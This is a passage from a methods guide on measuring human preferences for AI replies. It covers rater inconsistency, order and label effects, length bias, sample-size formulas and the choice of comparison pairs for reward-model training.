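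Agreement between different people can depend heavily on how ties are counted. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compared research ideas, two people gave exactly the same verdict 44% of the time but avoided opposite verdicts 90% of the time. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, cites earlier work in which people agreed about 63% of the time with ties included and 81% with ties excluded. A repeat test should therefore report reversals separately from moves to or from a tie.

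The error rate also helps to judge how well a reward model could do. The researchers' model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, close to the 73.9% test–retest agreement. But test–retest agreement compares two noisy answers, while a model's prediction is compared with only one. With an error rate of 15%, a model that always predicted the usual answer would be right 85% of the time, so the researchers' model may have much more room to improve than the first two percentages suggest. If people instead chose at random on about half the pairs and never erred on the rest, the limit would be only 74%.

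### When there may be no usual answer

Researchers who calculate an error rate assume that people have a usual answer. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on two lines of research that cast doubt on this assumption. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same survey question at different times were only weakly related. Many people seemed to have answered without having an opinion, perhaps to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

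The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. A constructed preference differs from a non-attitude because it reflects things the person cares about. Someone may value both sympathy and brevity, and choose the warm or the blunt reply depending on which value they think of first.

Much of the evidence for constructed preferences comes from preference reversals, such as choosing the safer bet but setting a higher price on the riskier one. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) draws on a meta-analysis of this literature, with usable figures from 462 experiments in 54 studies. But reversals don't prove that people lack a stable preference. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) models people whose preferences are fixed but who find some options hard to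 compare. In its simulations, the simulated people often chose the safer bet and priced the riskier one higher, and never did the opposite.

### Conflicting ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of both problems in PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, where 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts. They used software to find pairs of items with similar meanings that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100.

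| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Median respondent's own rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

The PRISM rate is uncertain. In an appendix, the researchers apply the same similarity cutoff to 43,933 pairs and find that 54.9% are inconsistent, which fits the average difference of 23.7 points much better. But many of these pairs may not be real contradictions. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical replies. In the others, a respondent could have scored one reply higher because it was better.

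The researchers then narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the same person had scored the same model's reply to the same prompt twice. They sorted these by the likely cause:

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A correct answer about burying a geocache | 89, 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
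| Measurement artefact (confusion or carelessness) | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement that no one who leads an insurrection can be good | 63, 85 |

The 57% applies only to repeats that the researchers had selected because people's scores were inconsistent, not to PRISM scores as a whole. The researchers also relied on their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, which that rule nearly guarantees. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce the same scores.

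PluriHarms studied seven pairs of similar prompts. It treated three pairs as equivalent apart from wording, and 16.7% of the 281 responses to these differed by more than 30 points. In the other four pairs, one prompt seemed clearly worse, but people rated the milder one more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of 392 responses.

| Equivalent pair | Average scores | Differences over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
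| Executives at Goldman Sachs | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Disabling a reactor's safeguards | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Wording seems to have pushed people in a particular direction only for the reactor prompts. For the app prompts, individual scores moved just as much but the averages barely changed, as they would if the answers were noisy. The app prompts also differ in substance, since one asks how a researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them" and the other asks for detailed steps. A follow-up survey with only 15 participants found a significant shift for one of two rewordings.

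These results all concern ratings, which can change without reversing a comparison. Someone might give the warm reply 87 and the blunt reply 60 one day, then 54 and 30 the next. Both replies' scores would count as inconsistent, but the person would probably choose the warm reply each time.

### Is a 75/25 split a weak preference?

One reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that inconsistency reflects a weak preference. If someone picks the warm reply in 75% of contexts, a random utility model can record a modest preference for warmth, and a developer can reasonably train on it. Test–retest agreement would be 62.5%, and the formula would give an error rate of 25%. The data would look the same whether that 25% came from mistakes or from moments when the person really preferred the blunt reply.

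Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences. But they object that the model gives the same treatment to people who have no preference and to people whose choices depend on something irrelevant, such as wording or order.

The objection that respondents may have no preference applies less to comparisons than to ratings. People who choose between two replies at random will split about 50/50, so with enough answers the model will correctly estimate that they have no preference. But when a developer pools their answers with other people's, the other people's preferences look weaker.

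Irrelevant influences are a bigger problem. Suppose someone always picks the warm reply when it comes first and picks it half the time when it comes second. If each order is equally common, they pick it 75% of the time, as would someone with a weak preference for warmth that doesn't depend on order. With more answers, the developer could estimate the 75% more precisely but still couldn't use it to tell these two people apart.

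### Failing to notice a swapped choice

People may also fail to recognize their own choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to each compare 20 pairs of AI replies. After some choices, Wu showed them one reply on a new page under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four times per person, this was the reply they had rejected.

Respondents objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none. AI raters, with some manual checking, traced each explanation to one of the replies where they could:

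| What the respondent wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not their choice | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted their original choice | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped reply | 21% |
| Gave reasons too vague to trace | 35.5% |

One respondent chose a reply that referred to Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The swapped reply said that Lucifer was a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon. The respondent praised the swapped reply as specific and accurate.

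This is good evidence that people's explanations can be unreliable, so a developer who asks respondents to explain their choices in a pilot should keep both replies on screen. The evidence also suggests that respondents won't reliably notice if software records the wrong choice.

Respondents' failure to object to the swaps is much weaker evidence that their original preferences were unstable. The page didn't show the other reply, so to object, respondents had to remember two unfamiliar texts and be willing to contradict the software. Nine people who hadn't objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so not everyone who stayed silent had missed it. And in about a third of the swaps, people defended the wrong reply with reasons that fitted the one they had chosen, which suggests that they remembered something about their original choice.

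A person with a firm preference might have a poor memory for text, and a person who chose at random might remember the choice perfectly. Telling these cases apart requires showing both replies again and asking for a new choice, but Wu left test–retest stability to future work. Wu also trained reward models on deliberately reversed choices, but that experiment tested how much damage errors do, not how often people make them.

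### Whether to drop inconsistent respondents

The case for filtering is strongest for people who guess, because answers with an error rate of 50% add only noise. For everyone else, reducing the weight of their answers makes more sense than discarding them. If a person's error rate e is the same on every pair, the evidence in one of their answers is proportional to ln((1 − e) / e), which is 0 for a guesser, 1.39 at an error rate of 20% and 2.94 at 5%. One answer from someone who errs 5% of the time therefore provides about as much evidence as two answers from someone who errs 20% of the time.

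A developer has to estimate each person's error rate from a few repeats. Suppose they show everyone 20 repeats and drop anyone whose answers match on fewer than 12. They would lose 16% of respondents whose true error rate was 20%, and keep 25% of those who guessed every time. They would also keep anyone who always picks the left reply if the order never changes, because that person's answers would match on every repeat.

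Filtering out inconsistent respondents changes whose views count, even when the filter identifies them accurately. People who find two replies nearly equal will contradict themselves more often than people who strongly prefer one. The filter therefore removes more of the people with weak preferences, and the remaining responses overstate how much people care which reply they get.

The PluriHarms results show that the effects of filtering are hard to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They grouped prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and filtered people by how much their scores varied within a theme compared with a random selection of their own scores, not by whether they gave the same answer when asked again. On this measure, someone who scores every self-harm prompt at 90 looks consistent, while someone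 who gives 10 to a question about warning signs and 90 to a request for instructions looks inconsistent, though the second person may simply have read more carefully.

The half of respondents who looked more consistent rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes verdicts more lenient, but the measure may instead give higher consistency scores to people who condemn whole topics. They then simulated panels of five people. The majority verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew panels only from the more consistent half instead of from everyone, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They don't explain how the 18.6% follows from these counts, or report how many verdicts would change if they dropped a random half of respondents.

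Developers also can't avoid the problem by recruiting different people, because age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the variation in this measure. Carelessness doesn't seem to fully explain the problem either, since Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. They leave open whether filtering or weighting produces better reward models.

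A safer policy is to exclude people only for failing questions with a clear answer, such as catch trials or ratings of a reply that only repeats the prompt. Developers can keep everyone else and publish the results with and without the least consistent respondents. They can also drop questions instead of people, for example by no longer asking about a reply to "Hello" if hardly anyone gives it a stable score.

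## Testing for order and framing effects

A developer can test for an order effect without asking anyone the same question twice. The software randomizes which reply comes first and records the order, and the developer then checks whether people's choices differ between the two orders.

Suppose 400 respondents each compare the warm and blunt replies once, and the software shows the warm one first to half of them.

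| Shown first | Chose warm | Chose blunt | Share choosing warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| Blunt | 110 | 90 | 55% |
| Total | 260 | 140 | 65% |

The two shares differ by 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 29, so chance is an unlikely explanation. To separate the effect of order from the preference for warmth, the developer can add a position term, d, to the Bradley–Terry model:

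log-odds of choosing the first reply = u(first) − u(second) + d.

The term is positive if coming first helps a reply and negative if it hurts. When the warm reply comes first, the odds of choosing the first reply are 150 to 50, and the log-odds are 1.10. When the blunt reply comes first, they are 90 to 110, and the log-odds are −0.20. If w is the utility of the warm reply minus that of the blunt one, then

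w + d = 1.10 and −w + d = −0.20.

Adding the equations gives d = 0.45, so coming first multiplies a reply's odds of winning by about 1.6. Subtracting them gives w = 0.65, so the warm reply would win 66% of the time without an order effect.

Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver introduced this term in 1977. Statisticians also call it home advantage, because it can describe a team that wins more often at home. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes software that can fit it. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of advertising in chatbot replies, uses a version that allows ties. Among people who pick a winner, the log-odds still follow the equation above.

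### Who sees which order

If everyone sees the warm reply first, the developer has only the first equation. The log-odds of 1.10 could come from a preference for warmth, from the order, or from any mix of the two.

In one set of science questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the correct answer was always option 1. People chose that option 38.2% of the time, compared with 20.9% in datasets that randomized the order. The paper treats the gap as position bias, but people who know the right answer also pick option 1, so the 38.2% may simply be their accuracy. The randomized datasets show little sign of a bias toward the first option, since people chose it slightly less often than the 25% expected by chance.

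Randomly assigning each person to see the pair in only one order prevents them from copying an earlier answer. But opposite habits can cancel out. If half the respondents always pick the reply shown first and half always pick the one shown second, each reply gets 50% in both orders and d is zero, even though nobody's choice depended on the text.

Counterbalancing within a person exposes these habits. Each respondent judges the pair in both orders, and half of them start with each order. Suppose 100 people do this and the shares choosing warm are again 75% and 55%:

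| Choices in the two orders | People |
|---|---|
| Warm both times | 50 |
| Blunt both times | 20 |
| First reply both times | 25 |
| Second reply both times | 5 |

Thirty people switched between warm and blunt. Noise alone would divide them about evenly between the last two rows, so 25 against 5 is strong evidence of an order effect. Under the logistic model, the utilities cancel and the expected ratio of those rows is e^(2d) whatever each person prefers, which gives d = ½ ln(25/5), or 0.80. The earlier calculation gave only 0.45 from the same shares because it treated everyone as having the same preference. Some people's preferences are too firm for the order to change, which makes the effect look smaller on average.

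People who repeat a comparison may remember their first choice, which would make the order effect look too small. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) describes models that allow for dependence between one person's answers.

It takes less work to randomize the order separately for every pair a person judges. Someone who picks the first reply in 30 of 40 different pairs probably favors whichever reply comes first, since only about one in 1,000 people guessing at random would pick it that often.

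### What a 50/50 mix hides

A developer might randomize the order and then ignore it. An even mix of orders stops position from favouring either reply on average, but the order still affects individual choices. Suppose a respondent would pick the warm reply 70% of the time if order had no effect:

| Position term d | Warm first | Blunt first | 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
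| 1 | 86% | 46% | 66% |
| 2 | 95% | 24% | 59% |
| 4 | 99% | 4% | 52% |

The preference is the same in every row, but the mixed share moves towards one half as the order effect grows. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes the same shift in choices made by AI models. A developer who saw only the 59% would estimate a utility difference of 0.37, when the true difference is 0.85. If order matters more for long technical answers than for short ones, the long answers will look more evenly matched than they are.

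Including the order effect d in the model corrects the compression if order affects everyone equally, but the developer still can't tell what each person wants. In the counterbalanced example, 25 people chose whichever reply came first both times. Counterbalancing splits their votes evenly between warmth and bluntness, but they might all prefer warmth, all prefer bluntness, or not care. Without further assumptions, the developer can only give a range for the share of people who prefer warmth.

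### Evidence of order effects in people

In the 2024 HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, respondents preferred the second reply in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written the second reply more often, or that respondents may have favoured the reply they read last. In separate helpfulness ratings, respondents also favoured the second reply, by 39.3% to 33.9%. This fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second, because respondents rated both replies in the same task, just before choosing.

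For one type of reward model, Wang and colleagues added copies of the data with the replies swapped. This makes the model less likely to learn that second replies are better, but the swapped copies can't undo whatever effect the original order may have had on the respondents.

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) report a larger imbalance in *PRIMEAPE*, a dataset of comparisons in seven languages. Excluding ties, people preferred response A in 58–64% of judgements on every criterion except safety. This would be a substantial order effect if the responses were randomly assigned to A and B, but it could just be a difference in quality if better models supplied response A more often.

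Clearer evidence comes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which in August 2009 stopped listing answers with equal scores from oldest to newest and began ordering them at random. According to *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019), older answers were up to 30% more likely to be chosen when listed first than when the order was random. An earlier study of the same change had pooled all the data and found no significant effect. The advantage of coming first grew with the number of answers on the page, so it may be smaller when people compare only two replies.

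Some Stack Exchange users may also have assumed that the site put better answers first, and so used the order as evidence of quality, even if it was poor evidence. Developers can prevent this by telling respondents that the order is random.

### Labels that name the author

A developer can test a label's effect in the same way, by changing the label while keeping the text fixed. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given style, such as science fiction or Cockney. The French writer Raymond Queneau wrote one passage, which participants read in translation, and GPT-4 wrote the other. Each person saw no labels, correct labels or swapped labels, with the passages in random order.

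| Labels | Share choosing GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

GPT-4's passages did 13.7 percentage points better when labelled as human-written than when labelled as AI-written. Applying the method used for order effects gives a label term of 0.28 and a utility difference of 0.19 in favour of GPT-4. That difference predicts that GPT-4 would win 54.7% of comparisons without labels, close to the actual 55.3%.

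The cause is less clear because the human label named Queneau, and some people may have deferred to a famous writer. Haverals and Martin tested plainer labels only on AI models. The effect may also be weaker when people can check the answer. One exercise banned the letter "e", which GPT-4 used nine times. Twelve of 31 people chose GPT-4's passage when it was labeled correctly, and only 6 of 33 chose it when it was labeled as Queneau's, though a difference this size could be chance.

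*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found that the stated author had no reliable effect on ratings when 254 people each rated one of two AI-written short stories. The average rating out of 7 was 4.72 with a human author's name, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no author. The study was too small to detect a modest effect, and the averages may hide differences between people. Participants with a low opinion of AI were more willing to recommend the stories when they carried a human author's name, but those with a high opinion of AI showed no such gap.

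Even without a label, people guess whether a human or an AI wrote a message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 39% of people who saw an unlabelled message thought a human had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. A blind comparison can therefore mix people with different beliefs about the author.

The effect of rewording a question is harder to interpret, because the new wording may ask for something else. In 10.2% of PRIMEAPE's comparisons, people preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on a different criterion. Someone can find one reply more natural and the other more relevant without contradicting themselves. A difference in answers is a framing effect only if both wordings ask the same thing. Reworded harm prompts present the same difficulty.

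### When a label gives a reason

A label is a frame only if it gives people no reason to prefer either option, and that depends on the question. The author's identity has little bearing on whether a passage sounds Cockney, but it may matter a lot to someone choosing a condolence letter. Knowing the author may also help people judge claims they can't check. In a survey experiment with UK adults, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people thought text was less accurate when it had an AI label. This may be reasonable if they have grounds to think AI makes more errors.

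Labels can also affect how much work readers think went into a text. Todasco and Cesare's participants estimated that stories took 148 minutes to write when they carried a human author's name, but 6 minutes when the same stories carried an AI label. Participants who gave longer estimates also tended to enjoy the story more. Some readers may value the effort itself, while others may take it as a sign of quality.

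Advertising makes it harder to distinguish a frame from information. Ai and colleagues took replies from 258 conversations and inserted the same short advertisement in four places. People compared the placements in pairs, with the advertisement marked "Sponsored" in one condition and unmarked in the other. The researchers converted the choices into scores that sum to one, so four equally popular placements would each score 0.25.

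| Placement | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.132 | 0.176 |
| Early in the answer | 0.235 | 0.208 |
| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 |
| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 |

Excluding ties and order effects, these scores imply that 56% of choices favour "late" over "after" without the label and 41% with it. If the label were just a frame, a developer might average the two conditions and conclude that people hardly care which placement they get.

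Labeling a product suggestion as an advertisement tells readers that somebody paid for it. A reader might welcome the suggestion inside an answer when it looks like the chatbot's own advice, but want it kept separate from the answer once they know it is an advertisement. These choices don't conflict, because the reader knew more when making the second. If the real product will label its advertisements, the developer should use the results collected with the label shown.

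These respondents may have learned less from the label than ordinary users would. In both conditions, they answered questions about the advertisement, such as which version made it easier to notice, so they knew there was one even without the label. They may have moved the advertisement to the end because a bracketed notice interrupts the answer, which is also a sensible reason if users will see the notice. To separate the effect of the interruption from the effect of knowing which text was paid for, researchers could tell everyone which text was paid for and vary only whether the notice appears.

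### Length and formatting

Length is harder to test than order or a label because it is part of the reply. People chose the longer response in 60.2% of PRIMEAPE's comparisons, but Mikhailov and colleagues warn that length and content vary together. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger pattern in blind votes between chatbots. The longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes overall, with its share rising from 57% when the lengths were similar to 81% when one answer was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. The paper concludes that people preferred complete and detailed answers, which is plausible, but people who mistake length for effort could have voted the same way.

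*JudgmentBench* (2026) tried to separate length from quality. In its original pairs, the output designed to be better was almost always longer, and people picked it 66.9% of the time. The researchers then reversed which output was longer and asked the same people to judge again. They concluded that this test could not isolate a bias towards length, because the extra words might contain useful analysis, and generating new outputs might change quality in other ways.

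In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length carried more weight than any other feature in people's ratings of AI replies. But participants who asked for shorter replies in their other conversations gave length less weight. This suggests that the weight on length is at least partly a real preference, since a bias unrelated to what people want would be unlikely to vary with their requests. About 24% of participants asked for more detail at least once, and 7% asked for something shorter.

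Formatting is also part of the reply. Qiu and colleagues found that how replies were written affected how similar they seemed, even after accounting for meaning. A list can make instructions easier to follow, so someone may have a good reason to prefer it.

Developers who want to measure taste should treat length and formatting as part of what people are choosing. Neither is a reason to prefer an answer when the question is about accuracy, and someone who picks a long wrong answer over a short correct one has made a mistake. Leaderboards that adjust votes for style have a different purpose from both, since they estimate how the models would compare if their replies had the same length and formatting.

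### Deciding before seeing the data

Before seeing the results, a developer should write down which changes will count as framing effects, along with the exact question respondents will answer. Otherwise, the developer can dismiss any unwelcome change as a framing effect. For each feature that might vary, the developer can ask whether a well-informed respondent could sensibly give it as a reason for their choice. For example, a respondent could sensibly prefer one reply because the other contained paid advice, but not because the preferred reply was on the left.

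Whether a presentation effect counts as bias can depend on the purpose of the study. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) compares chatbot answers that appear all at once with answers that appear gradually. Speed doesn't improve the text, but it is a good reason to prefer using one chatbot over another.

For the replies to the nervous presenter, the plan might look like this:

| Feature | Could it be a reason? | What to do |
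|---|---|---|
| Order | No | Randomize it, record it and include d in the model |
| Speed of appearance | Not when judging the text | Show both full replies at once |
| "AI-written" label | Yes, but it applies to both replies | Tell everyone that an AI wrote both |
| "Sponsored" label | Yes | Show it wherever users would see it |
| Length and formatting | Yes, when judging which reply to receive | Leave them as users would see them |
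| Wording of the question | Only if the meaning changes | Use one wording and test another in a pilot |

If the developer can't decide whether a feature is a reason, they should test both versions and report the results separately. Averaging the results would treat the feature as a frame without justification.

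## Choosing pairs, repeats and sample size

Suppose 60% of people prefer model A's replies to model B's. If everyone always answered according to their preference, A would win 60% of comparisons. With an error rate of 20%, A wins only 56%, of which 48 points come from people who prefer A and say so (0.6 × 0.8) and 8 points come from people who prefer B but choose A by mistake (0.4 × 0.2). An error rate of e multiplies A's lead over 50% by 1 − 2e, which here reduces it from 10 points to 6.

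A smaller lead takes more answers to detect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the standard formula for the number of independent comparisons:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²),

where δ is the lead over one half. For a test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the lead if it exists, z₂ is 0.84.

| Error rate | Observed share | Comparisons needed |
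|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 196 |
| 10% | 58% | 307 |
| 20% | 56% | 545 |
| 30% | 54% | 1,226 |
| 40% | 52% | 4,906 |

Lee applied the formula, with 90% power, to votes from Chatbot Arena, the earlier name of LMArena's leaderboard. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each, the median lead was 32 points, which takes 26 votes to detect. But six pairs had leads of 10 points or less, and the median lead among those six takes 506 votes to detect. A developer comparing two versions of the same model should expect a similarly small lead.

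Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the lead in advance. If A wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, the formula gives a required sample of about 731 votes. But the 95% confidence interval around that 56% runs from 42% to 70%, so the true requirement could be fewer than 70 votes or, if the models are equal, no finite number. It is safer to base the sample size on the smallest lead that would change a decision, and to use the pilot to estimate error rates and ties.

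### Several answers from one person

The formula assumes independent answers, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If each person gives m answers and the correlation between any two of them is r, the required number of comparisons grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, called the design effect. With 20 answers per person and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the required number rises from 545 to 1,063 comparisons, which takes 54 people.

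| Answers per person | People needed | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 545 | 545 |
| 5 | 131 | 655 |
| 20 | 54 | 1,080 |
| 50 | 38 | 1,900 |
| 100 | 33 | 3,300 |

However many answers each person gives, the study needs at least 28 people (545 × 0.05, rounded up).

A correlation of 0.05 might be reasonable when each answer concerns a different prompt, but it is far too low for repeats of the same comparison. Suppose 60% of people have a settled preference for one reply, 40% for the other, and everyone picks the wrong one by mistake 20% of the time. Two answers from the same person then have a correlation of 0.35, and together they provide about as much information as 1.5 answers from different people. For the same precision, the developer could ask 545 people once or 368 people twice (736 answers).

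### Dividing a fixed budget

If every respondent's answers cover many prompts, the variance of a model's estimated share of wins is roughly

V(people) / number of people + V(prompts) / number of prompts + V(noise) / number of answers.

The first term reflects how much people differ, the second how much the result varies between prompts, and the third the remaining noise. Repeating a comparison with the same person reduces only the third.

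| Spend more on | What improves |
|---|---|
| People | The estimate of what the wider population prefers |
| Prompts | The estimate of which model people prefer across everything users ask |
| Pairs of models | The ranking of more models, and the check that a single scale fits them all |
| Repeats | The error rate, and the separation of noise from lasting disagreement |

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) measured how much unnecessary repeats can increase error on an automated benchmark with no human respondents. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget mostly for new questions.

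Too few prompts can be just as wasteful. A thousand votes on the replies to the nervous presenter show which of those two replies people prefer, but they are weak evidence of which model writes better replies in general. In Lee's figures for MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of prompts, the share of wins for a typical pair of models had a variance of 0.066 between prompts, or about 0.05 after subtracting chance variation. Since the variance of a single vote is at most 0.25, votes on the same prompt have a correlation of roughly 0.2 or more. By the design-effect formula, any number of votes on one prompt is then worth at most about five votes on different prompts.

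Lee also reports that allowing for correlation within prompts made almost no difference on Chatbot Arena, but prompts there rarely recur, so there was little correlation to allow for.

The right split between pairs and repeats depends on the question. *Artificial Hivemind* used 50 prompts with 10 pairs of replies each and collected 25 answers on each pair, for a total of 12,500 comparisons. This suits a study of how people disagree about particular replies, although 25 answers leave a margin of error of about 20 percentage points on each pair. A study that ranks models would do better with thousands of prompts and one answer on each.

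A developer who wants to know how much people care needs repeats. Suppose 70% of people prefer the warm reply by one unit of utility on the logistic scale and 30% prefer the blunt one by four. The warm reply wins 52% of votes, although the blunt one's average utility is half a unit higher. The warm reply would also win 52% if everybody had the same very slight preference for it. A second answer from each person distinguishes the two cases, because people would repeat their first choice 71% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second.

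Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that ranking models by average utility takes few repeats. The number needed per person and task grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models. The obvious method, estimating each person's utilities separately and averaging them, needs a number that grows at least as fast as 1/Δ². The proof assumes that utilities have known limits, that everyone has the same known amount of noise, and that people don't remember their earlier answers.

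### Which pairs to compare

Comparisons can rank two models against each other only if a chain of compared pairs connects them. If people compare only A with B and C with D, more votes on those pairs won't show whether A beats D. Adding a pair that links the two groups, such as B and C, puts all four models on one scale.

The bridge needs enough comparisons. Suppose the models are about equally good and the developer has 210 comparisons. With 100 on A–B, 100 on C–D and 10 on the bridge, the standard error of the utility difference between A and D is 0.69. Putting 70 on each reduces it to 0.41.

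Research on school essays, where comparing pairs is an alternative to marking, suggests a rule of thumb of about 10 comparisons per item. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 101 datasets in which that number was generally enough for a reliable scale. The rule suits a large set of essays of very different quality, but for four similar models it would mean only 20 comparisons in total.

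Some pairs also yield more information than others. Under the logistic model, one answer gives p(1 − p) units of information about the utility difference, where p is the probability of choosing A. This is 0.25 when the options are equal, 0.09 when one wins 90% of the time, and 0.01 when it wins 99%. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

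But people's answers are also least stable on near-equal pairs and, as *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) notes, slowest. Framing affects these answers more, too. With the position term of 0.45 from the earlier example, swapping the order of two equally good replies moves the share choosing one of them by 22 points, from 61% to 39%. If one reply would win 90% of the time without a position effect, the same swap moves its share by only 8 points. A developer who concentrates on close pairs therefore has to balance the order of the replies carefully.

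### Choosing pairs by D-optimal design

D-optimal design picks the set of comparisons that gives the most precise joint estimate of all the utilities. Shen and colleagues apply it to reward models in five steps:

1. Describe each reply by a list of numbers, taken from the last layer of the current reward model. A pair is then the difference between two lists, x.
2. Use the reward model to predict p, the probability that a respondent picks the first reply.
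3. Calculate the pair's information, p(1 − p)xxᵀ, which is a matrix. It is large when the replies differ in many ways but the choice between them is close.
4. Add up the matrices for each possible batch of pairs, and choose the batch whose total has the largest determinant.
5. Collect the answers, retrain the reward model and start again.

A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible utilities. With three models, the determinant reduces to

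w(AB)·w(AC) + w(AB)·w(BC) + w(AC)·w(BC),

where each w is the number of comparisons of that pair multiplied by p(1 − p). Every product in the sum links all three models, so a plan that leaves one model unconnected scores zero. Suppose A and B are equally good and each beats C 90% of the time, and the developer can afford 300 comparisons:

| A–B | A–C | B–C | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
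| 150 | 150 | 0 | 506 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 531 |
| 136 | 82 | 82 | 556 |

The last row is the D-optimal plan. It gives more comparisons to the close pair but still includes both pairs with C. An equal split would need only about 2% more comparisons to match it, so with a handful of models the developer can skip the calculation.

D-optimal selection is more useful when there are thousands of possible pairs. Shen and colleagues drew 500 prompts per round with 10 replies each, which gives 22,500 possible pairs, and selected between 125 and 1,000 of them. Across three language models and two datasets, D-optimal selection produced better and more stable reward models than the alternatives, which included always picking the closest pairs. But the answers came from other reward models, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with people who get tired or change their minds.

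Smaller batches worked better because the reward model could guide each new selection. Small batches can be impractical with human respondents, so Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose all the pairs before anyone answers. They generate many replies per prompt, which is cheap, and pay people to compare only the most informative pairs.

The same approach can select respondents. Liu and colleagues describe methods that jointly choose a comparison and the person to ask. This may suit factual questions, where some people know more than others, but for questions of taste it would give more influence to people whose answers are easiest to learn from.

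### Choosing pairs adaptively

An adaptive method uses the answers so far to decide what to ask next. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, tested this one on 10 language models:

1. Compare pairs that link separate groups of models until a chain of wins leads from every model to every other. Without such chains, some Bradley–Terry scores would be infinite.
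2. Estimate every model's score.
3. With probability 0.9, pick a random pair from the current top five. Otherwise, pick a random pair from all 10 models.
4. Record the answer and the probability of having picked that pair.
5. Update the scores and return to step 3.

This devotes most of the comparisons to the top of the ranking. In a related test, which also used a reward model in place of respondents, the method instead focused on models that might still be the best. After 10,000 comparisons, it correctly certified the best model in 52% of trials, compared with 38% when it picked pairs at random.

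*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations on data from WMT, a competition between translation systems. The study used scores for single translations rather than comparisons, and picked each system for scoring with a probability inversely proportional to its current rank. This ranked the best systems more accurately than giving every system the same number of scores.

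Adaptive selection can bias the resulting estimates. Suppose a model wins half its comparisons in the long run, but gets a second comparison only if it wins the first. Its recorded win rate will be 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time, and 100% a quarter of the time. The average is 37.5%, below the true 50%, because the model gets no chance to make up for a first loss.

A second bias arises when no single scale fits all the pairs. For example, model A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. The fitted scores then depend on which pairs people compared most often, and collecting more answers in the same proportions won't remove this bias.

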